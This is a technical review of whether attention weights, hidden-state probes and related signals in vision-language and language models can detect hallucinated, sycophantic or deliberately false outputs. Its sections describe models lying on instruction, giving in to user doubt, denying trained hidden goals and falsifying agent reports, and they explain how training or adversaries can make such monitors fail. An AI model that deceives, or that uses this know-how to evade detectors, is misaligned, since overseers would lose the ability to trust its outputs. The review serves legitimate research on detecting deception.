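Two controls make disruption an unlikely explanation. Replacing the stored image with an identical one reproduced the text token for token in all 59 cases checked. Recolouring an object elsewhere in the drawing changed accuracy by about 1 point, within the margin of error.

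Neither test proves that the model stopped depending on the image because it had written the colours down. By that stage it had also done more computation and may already have computed the count. The before-and-after results come from one model and artificial drawings. A second model, InternVL3-14B, showed some of the other patterns, but supplying descriptions had less effect on it in the two-question task.

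### Three red cups

Suppose a photograph shows three red cups on a shelf, and a model captions it "three red cups on a wooden shelf". The user then asks, "How many cups are there?" and the model answers "Three." A monitor might record these invented shares of attention:

| Word the model is about to write | Image | Earlier words "three red cups" |
|---|---|---|
| "three" in the caption | 0.40 | none yet |
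| "Three" in the answer | 0.03 | 0.60 |

A monitor that flags answers when attention to the image is below 0.10 would flag this one, although it is true and the count came from the photograph. The model had read the image earlier and written down the number, which it then used for its answer.

Following the attention weights back through the layers would recover only part of this history. The model chose "three" at the position just before it, and the token stands for the number three even if its own position never attends to the image. A monitor must therefore check what the model attended to at the step where it chose the word.

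Three interventions could confirm the route:

- Block the image only during the second answer. The model should still write "Three."
- Block it from the first word of the question that prompted the caption. The caption should become unreliable, and the second answer with it.
- Change "three" to "four" in the caption and recompute everything after it. If the answer becomes "Four", the model was reading its own text.

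If the caption had mentioned a microwave that isn't there and the user asked whether the kitchen has one, the model might answer "Yes" with the same 0.03 of its attention on the image and 0.60 on its earlier words. The only difference would be that the word "microwave" in the caption came from the language prior. Low attention to the image is a better reason for suspicion when the user asks about something the caption doesn't mention, such as whether one of the cups is chipped. Even then, the question's tokens may have attended to the cup and passed information about it to the answer.

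To avoid false alarms, a monitor would have to trace each claim back through the model's earlier words and the tokens of the question to where the information entered, then test whether the image mattered there. It would also have to detect whether someone had changed the image since then, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. This is much more work than adding up one row of attention weights.

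### Why a zero knockout effect proves little

A model may have used an image even if blocking it during the answer changes nothing. One reason, as the cups show, is that the model may have read the image before the block began.

A model can also switch to another route when its usual one is blocked. By copying hidden states between two intact runs, Salazar and colleagues showed that Qwen3-VL-4B normally names objects by attending directly from the final position to the image tokens. Blocking this attention in every layer didn't reduce accuracy, which rose by 1.4 points on natural photographs, because the question's tokens also held enough visual information. When the researchers replaced the photograph with random noise and supplied only the question's hidden states from the original run, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly.

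Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on the relative positions of objects, but by only 2.7 points on naming them. So a knockout can reveal that a model depends on the blocked attention when it has no good substitute, and a large loss is more informative than a small one.

An average of zero can also hide changes in individual answers. If the block corrects five answers and spoils five others, accuracy stays the same although the image mattered in ten cases. Even when no answer changes, a small test leaves room for rare effects. With no changes in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change is

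1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 85 images this is 4.2%, so the block could still change about one answer in 24.

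## Can attention expose a deliberately false description?

An attention knockout can show that a model needed the photograph to produce its description, but a model that lies about the photograph needs it too. Attention to the input can therefore be evidence that the model used it, but doesn't show that the description is honest. Attention to the reason for lying might reveal a lie. Researchers have found heads that attend to such reasons, but they have not found that those heads' attention weights distinguish lies from honest answers.

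### The attention pattern of a lie

Suppose the prompt for the kitchen photograph adds that a letting agent wants the room to sound well equipped. A model can invent the microwave without using any information about the counter, but to lie about it, the model must have the truth available when it chooses its words. Veikherman and colleagues found correct content in the image tokens during ordinary errors too, so a bare counter encoded there isn't enough to make the description a lie. That information must also reach the computation that picks the false word, and only attention can carry it there.

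This gives a prediction for each case:

| Description | Information from the counter reaches the answer | The agent's wish affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | Yes | No |
| Honest misreading | Yes | No |
| Invention | Not needed | Not needed |
| Lie | Yes | Yes |

The middle column can't distinguish lies from honest descriptions. Suppose that 1,000 descriptions include 900 honest ones, 80 inventions and 20 lies, and that strong attention to the counter occurs in 90% of the honest descriptions, 90% of the lies and 40% of the inventions. Then 860 descriptions show strong attention: 810 honest ones, 32 inventions and 18 lies. If we keep only those 860, the share of inventions falls from 8% to 3.7%, but the share of lies rises slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

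Weak attention at the word "microwave" doesn't rule out a lie either, because the model may have read the counter earlier.

The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that low attention to the image is stronger evidence against a model's claim to have rechecked it. A model that puts a microwave in every listing without checking, regardless of whether the kitchen has one, may show the same attention pattern as a model that invents details.

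### Heads that read the motive

The argument fails if a lie leaves a trace in the last column of the table. When the prompt contains the motive for lying, information about it must reach the false word through attention, so some heads should attend to it. A monitor could use this only if those heads attended to the motive differently when the model acts on it. An honest model may attend to the agent's wish just as much before declining to follow it. If training has built the motive into the model's weights, the prompt contains no words about it for any head to attend to.

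Experiments on text support the first part of this argument, which predicts that the truth appears before the lie. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to lie when answering simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They used the logit lens to see which words the model favoured between the question and the answer, where a chat model's input has a few fixed formatting tokens. At the question mark, late layers favoured "Canberra". A few tokens later, the favoured word shifted between false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model finally wrote "Melbourne".

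They then blocked attention links on 200 examples. The model lied less well when the formatting tokens couldn't attend to the subject, "Australia", around layer 10, or to the words asking for a lie, around layers 11 and 12. The last position picked up the result around layer 13. Switching off attention at the formatting tokens made little difference when the model answered truthfully. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

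Huan and colleagues found that switching off just 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads brought false answers down to its ordinary error rate. They chose the heads one at a time, each time adding the one whose removal reduced lying most. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly by default and falsely when told to lie. In one longer example, the model followed an instruction to make things up and described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

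These heads helped cause the lies, but the experiment removed their outputs and didn't test whether their attention weights could reveal a lie. The model was explicitly told to lie, while truthful answers need no special instruction, so the same heads might handle any unusual request, such as answering in rhyme. The model also had the true answers in memory, whereas a lie about a photograph concerns something it has just processed.

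Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied sycophancy, an unstated motive for giving a false answer. When Gemma-3-4B answered a factual question correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", the model switched to a wrong answer in 40.7% of cases. The researchers trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish these cases from those where the model kept its answer. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. Pushing the outputs of selected heads away from the direction linked to switching reduced the rate of switching to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

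That comparison is between heads, though, and a monitor has to compare answers. A head that attends to the user's doubt may attend to it just as strongly when the model keeps its original answer. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as correlations. A model that gives in is also not necessarily lying, since the doubt may have changed the answer it would give to a neutral question.

Social pressure can draw a model's attention away from an image or video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that sycophantic prompts lowered attention to the video. The average drop was 0.019 in base models and about 0.053 in models trained to follow instructions, where the drop reached about 0.15 by layer 27. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) found that attention shifted from the medical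 image to socially loaded words, mostly in layers 10 to 25. Conversely, *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) found that training LLaVA to be less sycophantic raised its attention to the image in the higher layers.

A drop of this kind would be expected from a model that adopts the user's claim without consulting the image, which is closer to invention than to lying. Words expressing an opinion also take up some attention, so part of the shift could occur even in a model that then ignores them. If the drop reliably accompanied lies, the argument would be wrong and attention could expose them, but *Stress Tests REVEAL* leaves the knockout test that could settle the cause to future work. The normal level also varies widely between models. Under neutral prompts, the ratio of attention on the video to attention on the user's claim was 17.7 in Qwen2's base model and 3.9 in Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned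 one.

Strong attention to the truth also doesn't guarantee a true report. Ou (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* that a model's attention to its real request can rise without affecting its false account of that request.

### Noticing a blank image and answering anyway

Hong and Quan tried to separate models that ignore an image from models that notice something wrong with it and still give the kind of answer a user expects. They used 1,000 questions about images and nine open VLMs of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their method compares probabilities and doesn't use attention weights. Each model sees a question once with its photograph and once with a black image, and the analysis has three stages:

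1. **Does the model register the black image?** For statements such as "The image is completely black", they compute the average log-probability per token with each image. The score is the largest increase when the black image replaces the photograph.
2. **Does the image affect the output?** They measure how far the probabilities for the next token differ between the two images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. They average it over the 30% of positions where it is largest.
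3. **What does the model write about the black image?** It may refuse or point out the problem, or it may commit to an answer.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the microwave?" and the statement about a black image has an average log-probability of −4.0 with the photograph and −1.5 with the black image. The first score is then 2.5, which passes the threshold of 1.5 (equivalent to each token becoming about 4.5 times as probable). If the second score also passes its threshold of 1.0 and the model still answers "White", Hong and Quan call the result visual sycophancy.

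| Category | Registers the black image | Output depends on the image | Response to the black image | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Commits to an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. Hong and Quan withdrew that figure because their old test counted many explicit refusals as sycophancy.

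The rate depends heavily on the model. It was 71.8% for Pixtral-12B and 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Larger models of the same generation did worse. The rate rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Vision. The newer Qwen3-VL models almost always refused, perhaps because of changes in their later training.

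Two people also read a sample of the responses. In 20 of the 25 visual-sycophancy cases they agreed on, the model answered directly without indicating that the image was blank.

Attention is a poor test of sincerity in these cases because the output depends on the image tokens, yet the description is still made up. However, the 35.8% rate does not measure how often the models lie, since nobody pressed them to please, and a statement can become several times as probable while remaining unlikely. Raising the second threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the rate to 14.7%. Some questions can also be answered reasonably from general knowledge, and those answers count as commitments.

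### The sentence that commits a model to deceiving

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so there may be an identifiable point at which a model settles on a lie. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for this point in four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They built five situations that reward deception without telling the model to deceive. One is a card game with bluffing. In the others, the model plays a maze guide paid for each instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a car seller who knows about hidden defects, or a job candidate who could invent a better offer. Each simulation records the true facts, so a program can label the outcome.

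To locate the decision, they proceed as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning after sentence k and let the model finish it 50 times. The share of deceptive endings is p(k).
2. In a trace that ended in deception, use a binary search to find an early cut where p(k) exceeds 0.5.
3. Make further cuts where p(k) rises most, for eight rounds.
4. Mark sentence k as a commitment to deception if p(k) − p(k−1) is greater than 0.3.

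For example, suppose a car seller's reasoning leads to concealment in 12 of 50 continuations (0.24). After the next sentence, "I'd better not bring up the brakes", it leads to concealment in 44 of 50 (0.88). That sentence is identified as the commitment because the rate rises by 0.64.

Only some deceptive traces contained such a sentence, from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, it came 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other traces, the tendency to deceive presumably built up gradually or was there from the start, so a monitor that looks for a sudden commitment would miss them.

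Merrill and Srivastava then tested whether attention at the end of a sentence reveals that it is a commitment. Their grounding features measure how much attention goes to the current sentence compared with nearby or earlier text. Concentration features measure how focused the attention is, and transition features measure how sharply either has changed since the previous sentence. All of them summarize the heads by their average, spread and extremes. A classifier learned from four of the situations and was tested on the fifth. The table gives its average AUROC:

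| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the current sentence | 48.2% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Hidden state in the last layer | 64.5% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Attention | 67.3% | 64.1% | 72.9% | 70.7% |
| Attention and a compressed hidden state | 70.8% | 70.1% | 75.5% | 72.8% |

Attention therefore carries some information about deception that transfers to new situations, and on three of the four models it did slightly better than the hidden state. Where the attention went mattered more than how focused it was. The comparison slightly disadvantages hidden states because it uses only the last layer, and probes often work better on middle layers.

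The same kind of features predicted commitments to honesty about equally well, with AUROCs of 66.0–71.1%. They may mostly detect that the model is committing to a choice, whether to honesty or deception. Position could also contribute to these scores, since commitments tend to come late and the main comparison has no position-only baseline. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move off the shortest path, which could be an honest mistake.

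When a model's reasoning is visible, reading it may work better than examining attention. In a check on 100 deceptive traces, most readers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the sentence in which the model committed to deceiving, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence. People could often recognise the decision, although simple word counts failed to transfer between situations.

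The causal evidence is stronger than the detection results. Merrill and Srivastava chose 0.8–8.3% of each model's heads using the card game alone, then replaced those heads' outputs during a deceptive sentence with outputs from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. In the other four situations, this lowered the deceptive sentence's average probability per token by 30.7–77.3%, while replacing the outputs of random sets of the same size usually lowered it by less than 15%. A small group of heads contributes to deception in quite different settings. But as in Huan and colleagues' work, the intervention changed the heads' outputs, so it doesn't show that anyone could recognise the deception from their attention weights.

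### Deception probes on hidden states

A probe on hidden states is meant to detect disagreement between a statement and what the model represents, which is closer to the definition of a lie than attention to the input is. The standard method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which used Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the training data as pairs of texts in which the assistant begins the same true fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and the text breaks off. Only the system prompt differs, calling the assistant honest in one text and deceptive in the other. The probe learns to tell the two apart from the hidden states of the shared words, so it can't simply detect the different wording of the system prompts.

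Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on other situations, including one where a model conceals insider trading. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

Performance can drop much further on other kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on the same 70-billion-parameter model to recognise true statements. The probes worked across five types of truth but did poorly on sycophantic lies and in cases where the user had asked for dishonesty and so expected a false statement.

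Cooney and colleagues tested lies that come from training instead of a prompt. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter models into 13 versions that each hold a belief and deny it. One version treats the user as a woman and translates "I went" into French with the feminine ending, but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, on which guessing gives 50%. The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on trained lies, and a probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%. A separate model that read the fine-tuned model's written reasoning scored 82%, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

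Such failures occur partly because probes learn the wording of typical lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. A standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 12% in these cases, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. They then isolated 190 replies, 78 of them lies, that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions in the hidden states derived from honest and deceptive role-play distinguished these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

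They had more success measuring whether the model knew the answer. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, followed each with the same scripted denial of knowing the answer, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. A false description such as "there is a microwave" poses the same problem, because the words are identical whether the model is lying or mistaken.

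Training probes on more varied data helps considerably. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts a well-known fact or something already established in the text. At test time, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and compared the probe's two scores. On eight fine-tuned models that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC was 90.4–99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. On falsehoods about politically sensitive topics, AUROC was at least 98% for every model except the smallest. Some of the models in this second test were far larger than those in most attention experiments.

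So Cooney and colleagues' poor results don't show that hidden states lack the information. But on the hidden-goal models, a complex probe did no better than a simple comparison of the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial (median AUROC of 90.8% versus 91.3%). One model promoted a fictional company to business customers and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to users on a free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to free users, the model may not "believe" it has the goal.

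A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

To catch every kind of lie, a probe needs some internal mechanism that is active whenever the model lies, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. A system that only looked up stored replies could give false ones without any such mechanism. Current models seem to have internal signals that accompany many lies, and hidden-state probes have so far detected them better than any attention measure. But these probes were tested on text, and detecting a lie about a photograph also requires establishing what the model saw.

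## Would the signal survive training or pressure against it?

Researchers tested most of these detectors on models trained without a detector in mind, but that may change. A developer could reward a model for passing the check, and an outside party could want to mislead whoever reads the attention weights. Ordinary training and decoding methods can also shift these weights, because many of them make a model attend more to the image to reduce hallucination. Methods that do this are already common, and they could unintentionally make a detector unreliable.

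### Why the signal is weakly protected

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the usual training rewards influence a VLM's attention only through the probabilities of the output words. If two attention patterns give a word the same probability, the reward does not favour the one that a monitor can read. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed with retrained classifiers how different two such patterns can be.

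The attention weight on an image token can fall without reducing the token's contribution if its value vector grows longer. Information can also travel through intermediate tokens, as it did when the model answered "Three" from its own caption about the red cups. Training can therefore change the attention weight at the final word without changing the answer or its real source.

### Rewarding attention to the image

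Some developers reward attention directly. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, trained open VLMs to attend to the object that a question is about. With a as the average weight on a patch of that object and v as the average weight on any patch of the image, their reward is

reward = tanh(log(a / v))

The reward is 0 when the object's patches get the average attention weight and 0.8 when they get three times the average. Ou and colleagues measured it in the last layer, at the 30% of words where the model was least certain.

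On Qwen3-VL-8B, rewarding this attention along with correct formatting raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 59.6% to 64.0%, while rewarding right answers along with correct formatting raised it only to 60.9%. On InternVL3.5-8B, the two rewards produced similar scores (53.8% and 53.3%, up from 50.5%). Training the model to attend to the right place therefore seems to have been worthwhile. But the trained model attends strongly to the target object because it was rewarded for doing so, which makes strong attention weaker evidence that a particular answer depended on the object.

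Rewarding a model for its total attention to the image is less useful. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, and its average over six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary training. The average rose to 56.0% when they instead interrupted the model's reasoning with short statements about the image and rewarded it for judging them correctly. They gave this reward only when the final answer was right, because a model might otherwise collect it with trivially short reasoning. If the attention reward raised attention as intended, an attention monitor would have shown much better grounding even though the model's answers had hardly improved.

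In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) rewarded models for attending to the non-white parts of images in physics problems, which required no labels. Without a reward for right answers, this did no better than a reward for formatting alone. When they added it to a reward for right answers, accuracy went from 18.3% to 17.1% on Gemma 4 E2B and from 8.5% to 9.7% on Molmo 2, both within the normal variation between training runs. This kind of reward doesn't distinguish the relevant part of a diagram from any other line or label.

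*Faithful-MR1* (2026) rewards attention more selectively. To find where the image matters, it masks the relevant part and checks which words' probabilities change. It then rewards correct answers that attend more to the image at those words than elsewhere, so the model is still trained to produce the attention pattern.

### Misleading the person who reads the weights

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues trained small classifiers that relied on words to which they assigned little attention.

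Whoever trains a model can influence what its attention weights show, so a heat map from a supplier with an interest in the result is weak evidence, even if it displays the real weights. A party that supplies only the document or photograph has less control, but still has some, because every attention weight depends on the input. An experiment on small classifiers can't settle how far either party could mislead a monitor on a current VLM.

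### Ordinary training

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can shift attention even when no reward is based on it. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared three families of open vision-language models before and after this training. In all three, the reasoning text attended more to the image afterwards, mainly in the middle and late layers.

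They also measured how well the models used the image, counting a question only if the model got it right with the real image and wrong with a black one. This score did not rise consistently from one training stage to the next, although average benchmark accuracy did. Freezing either the middle or the late layers during training largely removed the gains, so the changes in those layers mattered. These changes seem to have improved reasoning about the image more reliably than perception of it.

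Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, found a smaller shift when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on games and navigation tasks. The ratio of the average attention weight on an image token to the average over all tokens rose from 0.340 to 0.358. Accuracy on simple questions about the images rose by up to 11 points. A fixed boost to the untrained model's attention to the image reproduced part of that gain, so here higher attention probably did reflect better use of the image.

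HWP, a training method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, 2026), deliberately makes a larger change. They found that most heads in LLaVA-1.5 put almost no weight on the image. During training, HWP multiplies each head's output by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1 to make the model rely less on a few heads. It also trains only on the half of the words that depend most on the image, which it finds by comparing each word's score given the real image with its score given random noise. After training, many more heads attend to the image.

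The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object. Plain fine-tuning used the same data without HWP's two changes.

| Model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | HWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.8% | 28.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4% | 28.2% | 26.4% |

More than half of each improvement came from the fine-tuning data. Both parts helped on the 13-billion-parameter model, where the random multipliers alone lowered the rate to 23.0% and the choice of words alone lowered it to 22.0%. Scores on MMMU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning about images, stayed within half a point of the original scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report how fluent the captions are or how many real objects they name, so part of the drop could come from captions that mention less.

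HWP could remove a signal that detectors use. In the original LLaVA-1.5, wrong answers came with weaker output from the heads that attend most to the image and stronger output from those that attend least. HWP is meant to even out this imbalance. A detector that learned each head's normal share of attention before HWP would also rely on outdated averages.

### Raising attention while the model writes

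Decoding methods change how a model generates text without changing its parameters. PAI, for example, raises attention to the image in every head. In tests by Zohrabi and colleagues, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 51.6% to 34.5%, and the captions named objects about as completely and correctly as before. It barely helped Shikra (53.0% to 49.9%) or MiniGPT-4 (30.6% to 29.3%).

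Such methods can make the writing more repetitive. Zohrabi and colleagues compared 500 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with and without an attention intervention. With it, captions were slightly longer but used fewer different tokens (49.5 instead of 53.8). The share of two-token sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. One caption about a pan of food kept repeating "rice pilaf with rice". Zohrabi and colleagues don't name the intervention, so other methods may cause less repetition.

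Yang and colleagues designed IKOD to avoid some of this damage. It keeps the normal computation, adds a second one in which averages replace groups of earlier text tokens, and then combines the word scores from both. In the caption example, 50 later words lowered the image's share of attention to 30/100, or 0.30. If 20 averages replace those words and each contributes 1, as each word did, the share rises to 30/70, or 0.43, even though the photograph is unchanged.

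The correction lowered the average share of captions with a hallucinated object from 36.9% to 32.4% across eight models. Its side effects were worst on LLaVA-OneVision, whose captions grew from 214 to 327 words but named only 59.7% of the real objects, down from 65.7%. A version that intervenes less at the start raised that share to 64.6%, but 33.2% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, almost the same as the 33.6% without correction.

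IKOD's second computation raised attention to the image at hallucinated words by 6.2 percentage points. This matters for detectors such as SVAR, which flag words with low attention to the image. A monitor could read the attention weights from the normal computation instead, but those wouldn't fully explain a word that both computations helped choose.

### Would an old detector still work?

With a threshold of 0.6, the SVAR detector flagged "microwave" at 0.45 and accepted "stove" at 0.95. If training adds 0.2 to every word's score, "microwave" rises to 0.65 and passes. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change and a new threshold fixes the problem. If training instead raises only "microwave", to 0.95, no threshold can separate the two words.

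A detector's flags also become less reliable as the model hallucinates less. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 130 of 1,000 objects are hallucinated, it flags 104 of them and 87 real objects, so 54% of its flags are right. If only 50 are hallucinated, it flags 40 of them and 95 real objects, so 30% of its flags are right. HWP produced a similar drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated objects, from 12.9% to 5.3%.

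None of the papers on these training and decoding methods reports a detector's accuracy on the same model before and after applying the method. SVAR partly follows word position because text dilutes attention to the image, so a method that counteracts the dilution might make SVAR less accurate or might leave a cleaner signal. One reason to expect lower accuracy is that just asking for small objects first brought SVAR and PAS nearly to chance on one model.

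Researchers could do the missing experiment simply by running a detector with a fixed threshold on the old and new versions of a model, using the same photographs. Because the new version writes different captions, they should also have both versions read one fixed set of captions. Otherwise, a change in accuracy might come from the captions rather than the attention weights.

### Defences

Keeping the monitor's score out of the training objective removes the incentive to satisfy it. Zohrabi and colleagues come close to this with HaloProbe, which scores candidate continuations from outside and leaves the model unchanged. Using it to choose among five candidates cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 25.8% to 15.6% on Qwen3-VL and from 34.6% to 15.0% on InternVL3.5, without making the models worse at naming objects. Selection still favours any candidate the scorer wrongly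 rates highly, but the labels used to count these errors came from COCO's annotators, so the improvement is real. Because the model was unchanged, the result doesn't show that a monitor stays accurate when developers train the model without using the monitor's score. The shifts that Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found happened without any reward for attention.

The same separation helps in evaluation. Lilienthal and colleagues judged answers with one language model during training and graded the final results with a different one, Claude Haiku 5.5, in case the trained models had learned to suit the first judge.

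A test that changes the input is harder to pass just by shifting attention, because it measures whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues ran such a test by comparing results with a black image. Attention weights rose in all three model families, but this comparison showed no steady improvement. Chen and colleagues used a grey image and found detectors that hardly depended on the photograph. But developers can also train on input changes, as *Faithful-MR1* partly does, so a reviewer should use changes that weren't part of training. These papers don't examine whether this kind of test stays reliable once a model has been rewarded for passing it.

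Combining signals helps only if they fail for different reasons. Attention to the image and attention to earlier words usually shift together, so word probabilities and hidden states add more. Chen et al. and Zohrabi et al. both found that detectors that combined signals did better than attention alone. But they tested accuracy on unmodified models, and further training can change all the internal signals at once. A separate encoder that compares the image with the text would at least stay the same when the model is trained further.

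The remaining option is to re-validate the detector after every update, including small ones. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, most of the change in what probes could read from the later layers came within the first three of ten checkpoints. Re-validation can show that a detector has failed, but it doesn't repair it. It also requires someone to check new captions by hand, and more of them when the model makes fewer mistakes. If 5% of objects are hallucinated, checking 1,000 objects yields only about 50 errors, and a measured detection rate of 80% would then be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

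## What else would a working check need?

Even a freshly validated attention detector only records where the model attended. It doesn't test whether the model would have written "microwave" anyway, and all its information about the photograph comes from the model that may have misread it. Several methods from 2026 fill some of these gaps by covering part of the image, computing gradients or reading hidden states. They differ a lot in how much computation they need, and the most direct test of whether a word depends on the image is a weak way to find false objects.

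### Covering the attended region

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, combine attention with a small intervention. For each object word, their detector, CADMP, works in five steps:

1. In every layer, average the attention to each image patch over the heads, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
2. Use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each layer's map differs from the previous layer's. Wen and colleagues call this drift.
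3. Find the largest drift and take the map from the layer just before it.
4. Paint the most attended 30% of the picture grey.
5. Run the model again with the masked picture and the same caption so far, and compute

ΔP = probability of the word with the original image − probability with the masked image

Suppose masking the region the model attended to lowers the probability of "stove" from 0.60 to 0.15, but that of "microwave" only from 0.40 to 0.37. This suggests that the model relied on that region for "stove" and on something else, probably the language prior, for "microwave".

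A small neural network takes the drift values and the probabilities as input. The table shows its AUROC and that of the word's ordinary probability on the models' own captions of COCO photographs.

| What the detector uses | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability, no masking | 71.5% | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| Probabilities before and after masking | 72.8% | 66.1% | 57.8% |
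| Drift | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Drift and both probabilities | 87.4% | 82.6% | 87.1% |

The extra run added at most 2.5 points to what the ordinary probability already gave, and on InternVL the result was lower. One likely reason is that masking tests where a word came from, while the labels record whether the word is correct. If the model mistakes a bread bin for a microwave, covering the bread bin makes "microwave" less probable, just as covering a real microwave would. The word "stove" may also stay probable after a real stove is masked, because the sink and the caption still suggest a kitchen. So these scores don't show that masking is a poor test of where a word came from.

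Attention did help to choose what to cover. Masking the most attended 30% worked better than masking a random, central or least attended 30%.

Drift looks much stronger, but none of the six detectors that Wen and colleagues compare with CADMP uses position alone. Total attention falls as a caption grows, and rescaling removes that fall, but the pattern of attention across patches could still change with position.

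### Multiplying attention by gradients

In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiply each attention weight by its gradient:

saliency = |attention weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight|

The loss is a number that falls as the model gives the word a higher probability. A link with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2 has a saliency of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues then average these saliencies over heads and normalise them within each layer.

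They apply this to the model's earlier words, not to the image. Across about 12,000 human-labelled words, the saliency of the preceding word averaged 0.47 for correct words and 0.19 for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gaps were about as large in Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL-7B.

This seems to contradict PAS, which treats heavy attention to earlier output as a warning. The two scores can differ because a link may have a large attention weight and a tiny gradient. But the idea behind PAS also fits poorly with a result from Zhang and colleagues. When they slightly raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to its most recent words, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.0% to 38.4%, so relying on earlier text is evidently not harmful in itself.

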